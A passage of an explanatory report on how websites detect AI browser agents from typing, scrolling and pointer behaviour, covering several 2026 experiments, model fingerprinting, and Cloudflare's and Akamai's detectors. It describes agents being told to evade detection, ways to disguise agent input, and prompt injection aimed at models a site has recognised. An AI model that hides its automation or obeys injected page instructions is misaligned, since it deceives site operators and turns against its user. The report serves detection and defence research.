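When an agent runs in the user's own browser, the log therefore reveals little beyond the order and pace of page requests. The airline would have to record behaviour on the page to notice when the extension takes over. Blocking on connection data alone would mostly stop agents that run in cloud browsers operated by their developers. Those developers are also best placed to identify their agents openly, and some already do.

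## Typing, scrolling and mouse movement: the UC Davis experiment

When an agent takes over a booking in the customer's own browser, almost nothing changes except the typing, scrolling and clicking. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis (UC Davis), recorded all three for seven agents and 56 students and tested how well a classifier could tell the visitors apart.

### Seven agents, 56 students and three tasks

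Their honey website had three tasks. In the first, visitors booked a flight. In the second, they searched a shop for keyboards, filtered for prices under $50 and put the first three results in the cart. In the third, they read a forum thread about which chatbot people prefer and posted a summary of it. Each visitor received a separate copy of the site at an address containing ten random characters. The server returned an error for requests to any other address, which kept stray crawlers out of the data.

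Five of the agents were commercial products: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open source. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, split evenly among the three tasks. ChatGPT Agent and Manus ran in the cloud. The other five ran on the researchers' MacBook, Windows laptop and Linux desktop. The students were undergraduates who used their own computers and took part for extra credit. Three rounds of three tasks per student would have made 504 visits, but the researchers report 546, so some students presumably did more.

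The page script yielded 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features. There are so many browser features because each possible value of an attribute such as the time zone becomes a separate yes-or-no feature. Of the behavioural features, 24 describe the pointer and mouse buttons, 16 the typing and 10 the scrolling.

The researchers used gradient-boosted decision trees to sort the visits into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a visit, such as whether the typical gap between keystrokes is under 20 milliseconds, and produces a score from the results. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each of which corrects some of the remaining errors of the earlier ones. The model then assigns the visit to the class with the highest total score.

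### Typing

When someone types a letter into a form, the browser reports that a key went down, that the field's contents changed and that the key came up again. Pasting produces a different event, and a program can also set the contents of a field without touching the keyboard at all. Wang and colleagues found agents that used each of these methods. They also measured how long each key stayed down and how much time passed before the next one:

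| Visitor | How the text arrives | Average gap between keys (ms) | Average time a key stays down (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Keystrokes | 120.4 | 97.5 |
| Skyvern | Keystrokes, but only for the last 20 characters of a longer text | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude for Chrome | All at once, or by keystrokes if told to type | 0.6 | 0.9 |
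| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted with Ctrl+V | – | 66.6 |
| Comet | Pasted, on Windows after selecting the field with Ctrl+A | – | 3.0 |
| Atlas | Pasted | – | – |

The students averaged one character every 0.22 seconds, or about 55 words a minute, which is an ordinary speed. According to Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes*, most of the 168,000 people who took an online typing test managed 30 to 60 words a minute, and some more than 120. Even at 120 words a minute, a typist takes 0.1 seconds per character, about twice as long as Manus, the slowest of the agents that typed. So although undergraduates are a narrow sample, a broader one is unlikely to have included people who type as fast as these agents.

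The gap between keys is a weaker clue for fast typists than the table suggests. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues found in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, the paper behind Aalto's figures, that people often press the next key before releasing the last one. A script that measures from one key's release to the next key's press then records a gap of zero or less, which is close to what some agents produce. The students often overlapped keys too, but their rhythm was much less regular than the agents'. The standard deviation of their gaps was 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 for every agent that typed.

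Some of these values come from the agents' source code. Skyvern's code sets a gap of 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, and the website measured 9.5. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds and holds each key for 1, but the website measured a gap of 5.3 and a hold of 10.2. Wang and colleagues think the browser was too busy to process the keystrokes as they arrived and handled them in bursts. If so, the same agent may type with a different rhythm on a slower computer or a heavier page, and a detector that relies on exact values could miss it.

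Corrections were a poor sign of a human, because the students used Backspace and Delete about as often as Skyvern and Manus did. Skyvern repeatedly typed text, deleted it and typed equivalent text, perhaps because it was trying out several versions from its model. Manus pressed Delete before filling in a field.

Of the 50 behavioural features, the most important to the classifier was whether a visit contained a paste event. A separate test supports this finding. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) had commercial agents fill in an online survey. Perplexity's agent triggered paste events, while Claude's triggered neither paste nor keyboard events, although the script did record its mouse movements. When the researchers disabled pasting, Perplexity's agent failed in all 30 attempts, while Claude's completed the survey in 18 of 30.

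But people paste too. Xu and Malkin's main study had 250 paid participants, none of whom seems to have used a browsing agent. The researchers suspected 8% of those on one recruitment platform and 84% of those on another of getting answers from a chatbot, largely because of pasted text. An airline's customers have more innocent reasons to paste, such as copying a frequent-flyer number from an email. Many also let the browser fill in their name and address, which puts text into a form without any keystrokes, much as Claude does. Students working through a test form presumably had little reason to do either, so the narrow sample could matter a good deal for this feature.

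In the forum task, the researchers told every agent to type its summary rather than paste it. Only Claude changed its method, switching to keystrokes less than a millisecond apart. Atlas, ChatGPT Agent and Comet pasted anyway. A website could not have recognised the pasting as a fault, because the page script recorded it but not the instruction against it.

### Scrolling and the pointer

All seven agents scrolled in jumps, whereas a person using a wheel or trackpad moves the page through a series of intermediate positions. Skyvern and Manus often went directly to the element they wanted, in no measurable time, and landed at the same few positions across visits. This suggests that they located the element from the page's structure. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent moved down in shorter steps, as though looking at each part of the page before going on, and Browser Use did some of both.

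The amount of scrolling distinguished people from agents less clearly. The students generally scrolled further and for longer than the agents, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded them in both distance and time. Scrolling distance also varied at least as much for Manus, Skyvern and ChatGPT Agent as it did for the students.

The results for mouse movement were much clearer. The agents' pointers jumped from click to click, and for each jump the script recorded only one pointer movement, a press and a release, all at the same spot. The students' pointers left continuous trails, so the researchers could calculate how sharply the path curved. The range of that curvature was the second most important behavioural feature.

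In the products that Wang and colleagues tested, the pointer appears directly at its target, but Kang and colleagues recorded it moving between clicks in other products, the computer-use agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compared 12 people with several bots and agents. Human visits generally contained more pointer movement and scrolling, though the difference was one of degree. People also varied most from visit to visit and bots least, with agents often in between.

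A website would also have to treat phones separately. When someone taps a touchscreen, the browser usually reports a mouse movement, a press and a release at the same point, so that pages designed for a mouse still work. This is nearly the same sequence that identified the agents. A script can distinguish taps from agent clicks if it also listens for touch events, but none of the 50 behavioural features covers touch.

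### What the high scores rest on

With people included, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.82 from browser features, 0.9994 from behaviour and 1.00 from both together.

The browser features did worst because different agents can have the same browser fingerprint. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude shared one on the researchers' MacBook. Atlas had run only on that machine, so it was the most common agent with that fingerprint in the training data, and the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. Skyvern was distinguishable because it misreported its time zone and screen size. On the same MacBook, it reported New York and 1920 by 1080 pixels, while the other agents reported Los Angeles and 1440 by 900.

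No student's fingerprint matched an agent's, but the students did not use the researchers' computers. Wang and colleagues warn that this result is weak evidence of what would happen elsewhere.

The score for behaviour is harder to fault if we accept the test's design. The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the remaining 1,500 or so, and a score of 0.9994 corresponds to about one mistake. But when an agent has booked the same flight more than 300 times from the same instruction, the classifier has trained on hundreds of near-copies of each of that agent's visits in the test. And if the researchers split the visits at random, most students would have had visits in both the training and test data.

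The test also contained only about 110 human visits, so a perfect score doesn't rule out an error rate that an airline's customers would notice. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of people would have about a one-in-three chance of making no errors on 110 independent human visits, but it would flag about 10 of every 1,000 customers.

### A task the classifier had not seen

To find out whether the classifier had learned anything more general, Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third. These are the F1 scores for each task they left out, next to the original result:

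| Features | All tasks familiar | Forum unseen | Flight booking unseen | Shopping unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Both together | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The researchers had expected behaviour alone to do worse, because the tasks call for partly different actions and even the same action can produce different values. A form with many fields generates many change events whoever fills it in, and a long forum reply takes far more typing than the name of a city. Claude is an extreme case because it set fields directly in the shop and on the flight form, and pressed keys only in the forum. A classifier trained on the shop and flight tasks therefore has no examples of Claude typing, and has to recognise it in the forum by its clicks and scrolling.

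These scores are more relevant to a real website than the 0.9994, which applies when a detector has been trained on hundreds of examples of every agent doing the same task. Few websites will have that data. An airline's own booking form is an unseen task for any detector trained elsewhere. The airline could send every known agent through its form a few hundred times and train on the results, but it would have to do this again whenever it redesigned the form or a developer updated an agent. It would also need examples of customers changing a seat, asking for a refund or comparing fares. A company that protects thousands of websites could hardly do this for each of them.

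Wang and colleagues conclude that browser features make the classifier more robust because they don't depend on the task. The features are independent of the task, but the computers in this experiment stayed the same when the task changed, so a classifier that had learned to recognise the researchers' Windows laptop in the shop could recognise it again on the flight form. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists spurious correlations and lab-only evaluation among ten recurring pitfalls in machine learning for security, and both could make the combined scores look more reassuring than they should.

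How much this matters depends on where the agent runs. ChatGPT Agent reported an odd combination of one font and 13 processor cores throughout the experiment, and a website could look for that combination whatever the visitor was doing. When an agent runs in a customer's own browser, the fingerprint mostly describes the customer's computer, so detection performance would probably be closer to the scores for behaviour alone.

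Those lower scores also count confusions between one agent and another, so they do not necessarily mean that the classifier mistook many people for agents. A simpler classifier that only separated agents from people might do better on a new task, since a pointer that leaves no trail looks the same on a flight form as in a shop. Wang and colleagues suggest that it might also do better on agents their classifier was not trained on, but they did not hold out any agents to test this. Their classifier would have to label a new agent as a human or as one of the seven agents it was trained on.

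### How soon a website could act

A site operator who wants to intervene can't wait for the visit to end. Wang and colleagues therefore cut the recordings off at 5 seconds after the visitor's first recorded action, at 10 seconds, and so on up to 180. The score levelled off after about one minute with browser and behavioural features together, and after about three minutes with behavioural features alone.

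Most of the agents also needed roughly three minutes to complete a task, so the classifier, using behaviour alone, reached its full accuracy at about the time the agent was finishing. This may still be early enough for a flight booking, because the airline can check a suspicious order before it issues the ticket. It is too late if the agent came to copy fares or to post in a forum where replies appear immediately.

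The one-minute figure is more useful, but it depends on browser features that the website can collect as soon as its script runs. It also comes from the familiar tasks, so on an unfamiliar page the score may level off at a lower value, however long monitoring continues.

### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also put their honey website behind Cloudflare's free service and switched on both of its controls for AI bots. AI Crawl Control lets a website's owner write rules for particular bots, while Block AI Bots is a single switch. They then had all seven agents repeat the three tasks. Cloudflare completely blocked Manus, but the other six agents finished their tasks.

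Manus was the only agent that the website managed to keep out. It is in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself.

Cloudflare blocked some requests connected with three of the other agents. During the visits by Claude and Comet, it blocked requests that ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User sent from the developers' servers, but it didn't interrupt the browsers on the researchers' machines. It also blocked some requests from ChatGPT-User, but ChatGPT Agent still completed its tasks. A site owner who looked only at the blocked requests could easily conclude that the controls had worked.

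Wang and colleagues compare this result with that of their own classifier, which detected all seven agents. The comparison favors their classifier, which had trained on these agents doing these tasks on this website, whereas Cloudflare's free service has to work on any website without preparation. Cloudflare's *Free*, its page on the plan, lists detection only of "simple bots from cloud hosting providers and headless browsers", and five of the seven agents did not run in a cloud. Cloudflare's *Business* adds "many sophisticated bots" to the list for a paid plan, which the researchers did not test. The comparison also doesn't cover Cloudflare's newer product. Because only agents took part, it can't show whether either system would have blocked human visitors.

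The experiment does show, more narrowly, that turning on the free controls against AI bots in the spring of 2026 did not keep out most of the agents an ordinary customer might use, which is useful for the owner of a small website to know.

### Agents that were not hiding

The researchers used the agents much as their developers supply them, and found no sign that any was trying to pass as human. Skyvern's false screen size and time zone were the closest thing to a disguise, but they made it easier to recognise. The scores therefore apply to agents that make no effort to avoid detection.

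A website may not need behavioural telemetry for such visitors. Xu and Malkin's survey asked respondents which AI tools they had used. Claude and Perplexity's agent completed 63 surveys and admitted to using AI in 61 of them, although they twice named ChatGPT instead of themselves. Asking this on a form requires no page script and doesn't record anyone's typing. When the survey began by asking respondents not to use AI, Claude refused all 30 times, and Perplexity's agent completed it only 7 times out of 30. Google's Gemini refused every version because the consent form made clear that the survey was meant for people.

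A survey gives an agent an unusually good reason to be honest because its purpose is to collect human opinions. An agent might answer a question on a flight form less candidly. The refusals also depend on developers, who decide how their models respond to such requests. Xu and Malkin told the agents to complete the survey "naturally without being detected". On the ordinary version of the survey, this instruction reduced Claude's completions from 5 in 10 to 3 in 10, and those of Perplexity's agent from 10 in 10 to 2 in 10.

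People who want an agent that evades detection are therefore likely to avoid these products and build on open-source software. The public code of Skyvern and Browser Use sets the delays between keystrokes as plain numbers that anyone can edit.

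## What the detectors pick up, and how long it may last: the Munich and Oxford experiments

Someone who edits those numbers changes only one of the signals that reveal an agent. Whether the others will last depends on where they come from. They could reflect the habits of the language model, the software that operates the browser for it, or merely the way researchers collected their data. Two experiments from 2026 help distinguish these sources. A team in Munich asked what distinguishes an agent from a person and from a conventional bot (a program that follows a fixed script), while a team in Oxford asked whether a website can work out which model is driving an agent.

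### Detectors with only two answers

Bot detection has traditionally sorted visitors into humans and bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how such a detector classifies an agent. They trained four types of classifier on examples of people and bots, with no examples of agents and no label for them. They then tested the classifiers on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude carried out tasks in Chrome.

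| Type of classifier | Agents labelled human | Agents labelled bot |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| SAINT, a neural network for tabular data | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| Random forest, a set of decision trees that vote | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| XGBoost, a form of boosted decision trees | 0% | 100% |

A classifier learns a boundary between the groups in its training data. The agents did not closely resemble either group, so many of them fell near the boundary, and their labels depended on where each classifier drew it. Both neural networks gave the agents an average probability of only 63% of being bots. XGBoost happened to rely on features in which agents differ completely from people, such as the lack of scroll events and of pointer movement before a click.

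The researchers then added agents to the training data as a third class. They trained three types of classifier, each on ten different random samples of the data. In all 30 runs, the classifiers recognised every agent in the test, with an F1 score of 1.00 for agents. Choudhary and colleagues call the earlier failure "architectural", because a detector with two labels cannot represent three kinds of visitor.

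The researchers added the extra label and hundreds of agent sessions to the training data at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show that the label made the difference. They concede in a footnote that a two-way detector would classify agents as bots if its training data labelled them that way. They also dismiss XGBoost's success as coincidental, although XGBoost used much the same missing events as their own three-way detector.

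The third label lets a website treat agents differently from bots. An airline, for example, may want to block a bot that copies fares all night but let an agent book a seat, and it can't do that with a two-label detector. For a company that already has a two-label detector, the more urgent finding is that it can't assume the detector will count agents as bots.

### What the automation software leaves out

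When someone clicks "Pay" with a mouse, the browser reports the pointer's positions on the way to the button, then a press and, typically about a tenth of a second later, a release. Turning the mouse wheel produces wheel events. The agent in Munich controlled Chrome through Playwright instead of a mouse. Playwright is a widely used programming library for controlling browsers, and it can click a button without most of the events that normally come first. The agent's clicks lasted less than 2 milliseconds, and none of its 1,025 sessions contained a wheel event.

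Choudhary and colleagues had expected the model to leave a trace in the agent's pauses and bursts of activity. They designed four features to capture this rhythm, including how much the pauses varied and how long the agent waited before its first action. They removed features one at a time, each time dropping the one whose removal hurt the classifier least. By the tenth step all four rhythm features were gone, and the classifier still detected every agent. The last two features it needed were the number of pointer movements per second and the variation in how long the mouse button stayed down. The researchers conclude that they are detecting automation software, not a model's reasoning.

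The classifier could do without the rhythm because the missing mouse events were already enough to identify every agent in these data. The rhythm may still contain information. When the Oxford team used the same automation software for every model, they found that pauses revealed a good deal.

Kang and colleagues' results support the Munich explanation. Of the three agents they ran on the same model, AutoGen and Skyvern produced almost no key presses, while Browser Use did type. The model can't explain that difference, so the agents' software probably does.

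The same experiment also limits how far the Munich result applies. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did move the pointer and press keys, so a detector that looks for missing events would have less evidence to use. Choudhary and colleagues expect other tools that control Chrome through the same interface as Playwright to leave similar gaps, but they say nobody has yet tested this prediction across tools.

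### Two features or five

To find out how little a website would need to record, the researchers trained 9,401 classifiers, one for every combination of up to five of their 17 numerical features. A classifier that used only the number of pointer movements per second and the share of clicks that came just after a sudden pointer jump found every agent, with a precision of 0.994. The pair of features left after the step-by-step removal also found every agent, with a precision of 1.00.

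These pairs separated people from bots less well. Averaged over all three classes, their F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.90. The best set of five features raised the average to 0.99, mostly by reducing confusion between people and bots.

A classifier that used only the straightness of the pointer's path also found every agent, but only because it labelled every visitor an agent. Its precision was 0.33 because a third of the test sessions were agents.

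The classifiers said to use "two features" probably had more to work with. According to the paper's description of the search, each combination also came with seven yes-or-no features, such as whether the session contained any scrolling or key presses. It still makes sense to want few features, because each one requires code on the page and adds to what the website records about its human visitors.

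### Three groups from three sources

The near-perfect scores are hard to interpret because each group of visitors came from a different source, and a classifier could do very well by learning to recognise the source. The human data came from a public collection of mouse recordings made while people solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to check for humans. The researchers simulated the bots, which never visited a website, by drawing values for each feature from statistical distributions, some of which they designed to overlap with human behaviour. All the agent sessions came from Claude and Playwright, on ten tasks such as filling in a form, logging in and reading Wikipedia.

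Choudhary and colleagues recognized part of this problem. The people in the recordings neither typed nor scrolled, so a classifier might have learned only that visitors who type are agents. The researchers therefore repeated the test without the yes-or-no features and those for typing, scrolling and pauses. With the nine remaining numerical features, the F1 score for agents was still 1.00. This rules out the simplest version of the problem for the nine features together, but the researchers report no such test for the pairs. The five features they recommend to websites include the regularity of typing and of scrolling, which they could not measure in their human recordings.

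Their test also did not examine the effect of the recording method. The CAPTCHA collection stored the pointer's position at fixed intervals, typically 240 times a second. The researchers reconstructed clicks from the state of the mouse button and converted the pointer tracks to 60 positions a second. The agent sessions consisted of events as Chrome reported them. Processing the CAPTCHA data this way could change the two features that mattered most, pointer movements per second and variation in click length.

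Using the same script to record people and agents on the same pages would settle this. The UC Davis and UMass teams did that, and they too found agents whose pointers jumped or whose text arrived without keystrokes, so the gaps left by automation software are probably real. But the perfect score is little help in estimating how many customers an airline would wrongly flag, because nobody in the human data was shopping, booking a flight or filling in a form.

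### Imitated pointer movement

The Munich researchers also gave the agent imitated human pointer movement, at four levels of realism. Their detector found the agent in all 1,274 of these sessions. The paper adds the 1,025 ordinary sessions and counts every session ten times, once for each retrained version of the classifier, for a total of 22,990 predictions without a miss. That total overstates the evidence because the ordinary sessions had also supplied the training data, and running ten versions of a classifier on the same session does not give ten independent tests.

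All the imitations also ran on the same automation software, so they left much the same gaps as before. The result is good evidence that realistic pointer movement alone does not hide such an agent, but it doesn't show how well the detector would work against an operator who changes more than pointer movement. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) describes an agent designed to hide the traces of its automation software as well.

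### Which model is driving the agent

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) assume that a website already knows its visitor is an agent and ask which model is behind it. They gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks: 600 questions to answer from Wikipedia and 450 shopping requests on Amazon. Each model attempted each task once, through a harness called Midscene.js that showed it only screenshots. Five of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ran on outside companies' servers, and the researchers ran the other nine themselves.

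A script recorded each agent's clicks, key presses, scrolling and moves between pages. The researchers used these records to calculate 41 features, such as the average pause between actions, the spread of click positions and the share of clicks that landed on links. They used no network addresses, headers or browser fingerprints. Since they did not control Wikipedia or Amazon, they inserted the script into the agents' browsers, but a website could include a similar script in its pages.

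Random guessing among 14 models would give an F1 score of about 0.07. The best type of classifier averaged between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks. Its lowest score for an individual model was 0.45, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one set of shopping requests. The paper's headline figure of 0.96 was for Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of Wikipedia questions, and one other model reached 0.97 on the second Wikipedia set.

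The classifier could recognise even a model that did the task badly. UI-TARS-1.5, a small model trained to operate screens, answered only 3% of one set of questions correctly, but the classifier recognised it with an F1 score of 0.90.

Pauses were the most informative features, especially how much they varied and how long a model took to begin. But a pause includes the server's processing time, so the classifier might have been recognising the servers rather than the models. To check, the researchers ran three models on two serving programs. A classifier trained on data from one program scored 0.83 to 0.84 on the other, and 0.70 to 0.73 without timing features, compared with 0.33 for guessing. They did not vary the hardware or its location, so a developer that moves its model to faster machines might still change the fingerprint unintentionally.

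### A fingerprint of the model and its harness

The harness mattered much more than the serving program. The researchers repeated two sets of tasks with six of the models and a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as screenshots. Guessing among six models would score about 0.17.

| Training data | Test data | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| One harness | Same harness | 0.80–0.83 |
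| One harness | Other harness | 0.10–0.21 |
| Both harnesses | Either harness | 0.74–0.81 |

The classifier had learned how Claude or GPT-5.4 behaves in a particular harness, and was nearly useless for recognising the same model in another one. Training on both harnesses fixed this, but only for those two. A company that writes its own harness can therefore prevent a website from recognising a model its classifier was trained on, intentionally or not.

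The fingerprints also depended on the website. A classifier trained on Wikipedia scored 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia. Even within the same site, classifiers trained on one set of tasks scored only 0.41 to 0.56 on another. Training on both sets together brought the scores back up to 0.71 to 0.81. An airline that wanted to recognise models would therefore need training data from a range of tasks on its own pages.

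It would also need fairly long visits. The average F1 score was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete visits. Each key press counts as an event, so an agent that types out the passengers' details might produce 100 events during one booking, while one that pastes them might finish with far fewer.

The classifier had much more trouble with models it had not trained on. The researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier could tell that model's visits from those of the models it had trained on. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Most models scored above 0.60, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when it was included in training, scored as low as 0.38 when left out, which means the classifier tended to rate its visits as more familiar than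 those of the models it had trained on.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, had some of the same difficulty despite much better evidence. They identified the models behind coding agents from a full record of messages, commands, file changes and test results, almost none of which a website receives. With separate training data for each harness, they identified the correct model from a list of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases. When the test included models outside that list, accuracy was about 80%, averaged over known and unknown models. Only one of the Oxford team's 14 models, Qwen3.5-27B, appears among those 24, although both papers date from 2026. A website that trained a classifier on the Oxford list would soon have found that most of its visitors' models were not in the training data.

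### Who gains from knowing the model

Suppose an agent reserves hundreds of airline seats overnight and pays for none of them. A fingerprint might suggest which company's model was involved, which would help the airline work out whom to contact, but it wouldn't identify the customer who was using the model.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* why the rest of the search is difficult. The affected service has a record of what the agent did, and the model's provider has logs that lead to an account, but neither can connect the two alone. The paper proposes that an authorised body place distinctive content where the agent will read it, then ask providers to search their logs for that content within a short period. A match leads directly to an account, without anyone having to recognise the model. This works only if the agent is still active, the provider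 keeps logs and cooperates, and the operator isn't running the model on its own machines.

Behavioural fingerprints could still help the airline decide which provider to ask first, but they are too unreliable for much more. With an average F1 score of 0.75, many identifications are wrong even when the right model is on the list, so an airline that accused a company on this basis would often accuse the wrong one.

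A hostile site operator can tolerate such mistakes more easily. The operator might try to take over a visiting agent through prompt injection, placing instructions in a page to divert the agent from its user's task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate varied widely between models, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competitors knew more about the agent's task than a site operator normally would, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

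A site that recognised the model could show an attack only to the visitors most likely to fall for it and show everyone else an ordinary page. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a security auditor whose own agent runs on a different model might then find nothing wrong. They also warn of pages designed to make an expensive model do unnecessary work that its user pays for.

Knowing which model an agent uses isn't always much of an advantage to an attacker. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on several families of models, and an attacker with one of these could use it on every agent. Still, current model attribution seems more useful to attackers than to investigators, because an attacker benefits from any improvement in the odds, while an investigator has to find the right company and then the right account. Service-side monitoring can't protect the user when the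 service is the attacker, so the defence has to come from the agent's side, for example through a model that resists injected instructions or a requirement that the user approve each payment.

### What agent makers can change

The makers of agents control most of the signals in these experiments. The harness determines how text and clicks reach the page, while the model and its servers determine how long the pauses last. Many products also share software. According to Choudhary and colleagues, Browser Use, Skyvern and another popular tool, Stagehand, all work through Playwright or something nearly identical. One update to a shared library could therefore change the traces of many agents at once. Website operators would probably notice only that their detectors had become less accurate.

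When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between agents' actions, a classifier trained on ordinary visits lost much of its accuracy. After retraining on delayed visits, it recovered most of the loss by relying more on what the agents clicked and which keys they pressed. Writing a standard browsing procedure into the instructions for four models had a similar effect. The F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.44 and rose to 0.96 after retraining.

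This is encouraging for websites, but the classifier's recovery depended on labelled examples of the changed agents. A detection company can produce such examples for any commercial agent by subscribing to it and running it, but not for one that a ticket tout has built for private use. Retraining may therefore keep a detector up to date with commercial agents while it falls further behind on agents built to evade detection.

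### Who pays for each round

Fitting the classifier to all 14 models took the Oxford researchers about three seconds, but collecting the visits took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the models on outside servers. The visits through the second harness cost another $680. These are modest sums for an airline, but they cover only two websites and a small selection of models and harnesses. The airline would have to pay again to update the classifier for each important new model and each new harness.

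A website would also get less accurate identification for its money as the list of models grew. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the average F1 score fell from 0.97 with two candidate models to 0.78 with all 14. A detection company can divide the cost among its customers, but only part of it if every website needs its own training data. Telling agents from people may need less retraining because it doesn't require a separate fingerprint for every model.

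An agent's maker, by contrast, can make a change once and apply it on every website. Some changes do have drawbacks, mostly for the user. Delays averaging 2.5 seconds per action would add 100 seconds to a 40-action booking. That may be too slow for a tout who wants to be first in the queue for tickets, but someone who copies fares overnight may hardly notice.

None of the experiments shows how often websites would have to retrain their detectors. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to become less accurate as agents change, but neither they nor the Munich and Oxford researchers tested their detectors on later versions of the same agents.

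Honest developers have little reason to change these signals on purpose. Their customers want a completed booking, and imitating a person would only slow the agent down. A developer that wants websites to accept its agent may prefer it to be recognised. But signals can disappear as a side effect of ordinary improvements. For example, a developer whose agent missed the hover button in the UMass experiment might fix that fault and, in doing so, make the agent's input more like a person's.

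Makers have more reason to disguise their agents if websites use detection mainly to keep agents out. If an airline blocks every agent it recognises, honest makers lose customers because their products can no longer book flights, which gives them a reason to remove the signals the airline depends on. They have much less reason to do so if the airline only limits how many unpaid seats a visitor can hold.

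## Detection on live websites: Cloudflare, Akamai and the problem of rare agents

Most airlines would buy detection from a company that already handles their traffic, such as Cloudflare or its competitor Akamai, rather than collect thousands of training visits and retrain a detector every time an agent changes. Both companies have described systems that judge visitors by their behaviour on the page. The companies have data on far more people than any university experiment, but they seldom know for certain which visitors are people, so their error rates are hard to establish.

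### Precursor: judging the whole visit

Cloudflare launched Precursor on 13 July 2026. Its older product, Turnstile, runs nearly three billion checks on visitors a day, at particular moments such as login and checkout. Elmore and Wolters present the new system in *Introducing Precursor* as a way to see what visitors do between those checks.

A website that uses Cloudflare sends its pages through Cloudflare's network to reach the visitor, so Cloudflare can add a script to them without any work by the site's programmers. The script records pointer movement, keystroke timing, whether the page is visible and which part of it is active. It sends these records back at regular intervals.

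On Cloudflare's servers, programs called evaluators check the records against each other, for instance to see whether key presses occur only while a text field is active and whether the pointer moves only while the page is visible. Software that sends keystrokes to the wrong place could fail the first check even if it imitated human timing perfectly. The results change the visitor's bot score, Cloudflare's estimate of how likely a request is to be automated. Evidence accumulates throughout the session, so a bot can't reset it by reloading the page. According to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026), the system can also recheck a visitor who has already passed a challenge.

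Elmore and Wolters explain the approach mainly through mouse movement. A human hand pivots at the wrist, trembles slightly and takes time to react, while software that imitates a hand usually adds random noise to a straight line or a smooth curve. They argue, plausibly, that such an imitation is hard to keep up for a whole visit. In the UC Davis experiment, however, the pointers of all seven agents jumped from click to click. Agents like these should be easier for Precursor to recognise than the bots in Cloudflare's example.

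Visits that a person and an agent share are probably harder. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore analysed 206 million evaluations on 73,438 zones (roughly, one website's domain each) over a 24-hour period after the launch. They report that behaviour often shifts from human to agentic and back during a session, and that this confirms what Cloudflare had suspected. But their evidence for these shifts is Precursor's own classification, and a detector that often mistook people for agents partway through a visit would produce the same pattern. They also don't say how many sessions the evaluations came from or what share of those sessions switched.

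Shared visits also make the accumulated score harder to interpret. If ten minutes of human browsing count heavily, they could hide an agent that takes over on the payment page. If the latest events count for more, Precursor might interrupt a loyal customer's assistant as it tries to pay. Elmore and Wolters do not explain how the score weighs earlier events against recent ones.

Cloudflare's documentation for the product, *Precursor* (2026), describes two settings. The default works in the background and may not verify every session. The stricter one, which Cloudflare recommends, shows a brief challenge to anyone without a verified session. It can block legitimate programs that don't return Cloudflare's cookie, such as the systems behind an airline's mobile app. A website can limit the strict setting to sensitive pages such as the checkout.

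The documentation warns that websites new to such checks may see more traffic with a bot score below 30, on a scale where low scores indicate automation. A site's owner can't tell from this increase whether Precursor has found more bots or misjudged more people. Elmore and Wolters write that Precursor improves precision, but they give no figures for precision, recall or false positives. *Cloudflare Precursor* (2026), an outside commentary written after the launch, found no independent test of the system's accuracy and no published error rates for different groups of users, such as people who use screen readers or only a keyboard.

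### Akamai: mouse events as words

Precursor gathers more evidence as a visit goes on, but an agent with a clear goal may produce only a few mouse events. Akamai designed its model for such short records and explains it by comparing mouse events to words. A single word reveals little about who wrote a sentence, but word choice, word order and the pauses between words reveal more. In this comparison, an agent's sentence is short and purposeful, while a person's wanders and backtracks.

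Akamai's model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Language models use a mechanism called attention to compare each word with every other word and learn which ones affect each other's meaning, however far apart they are. Akamai's model applies attention to mouse events. It might learn, for example, that a click right after the pointer first appears means something different from a click after the pointer has moved across several links. The transformer converts the sequence of events into a list of numbers, which a simpler network uses to classify the visitor.

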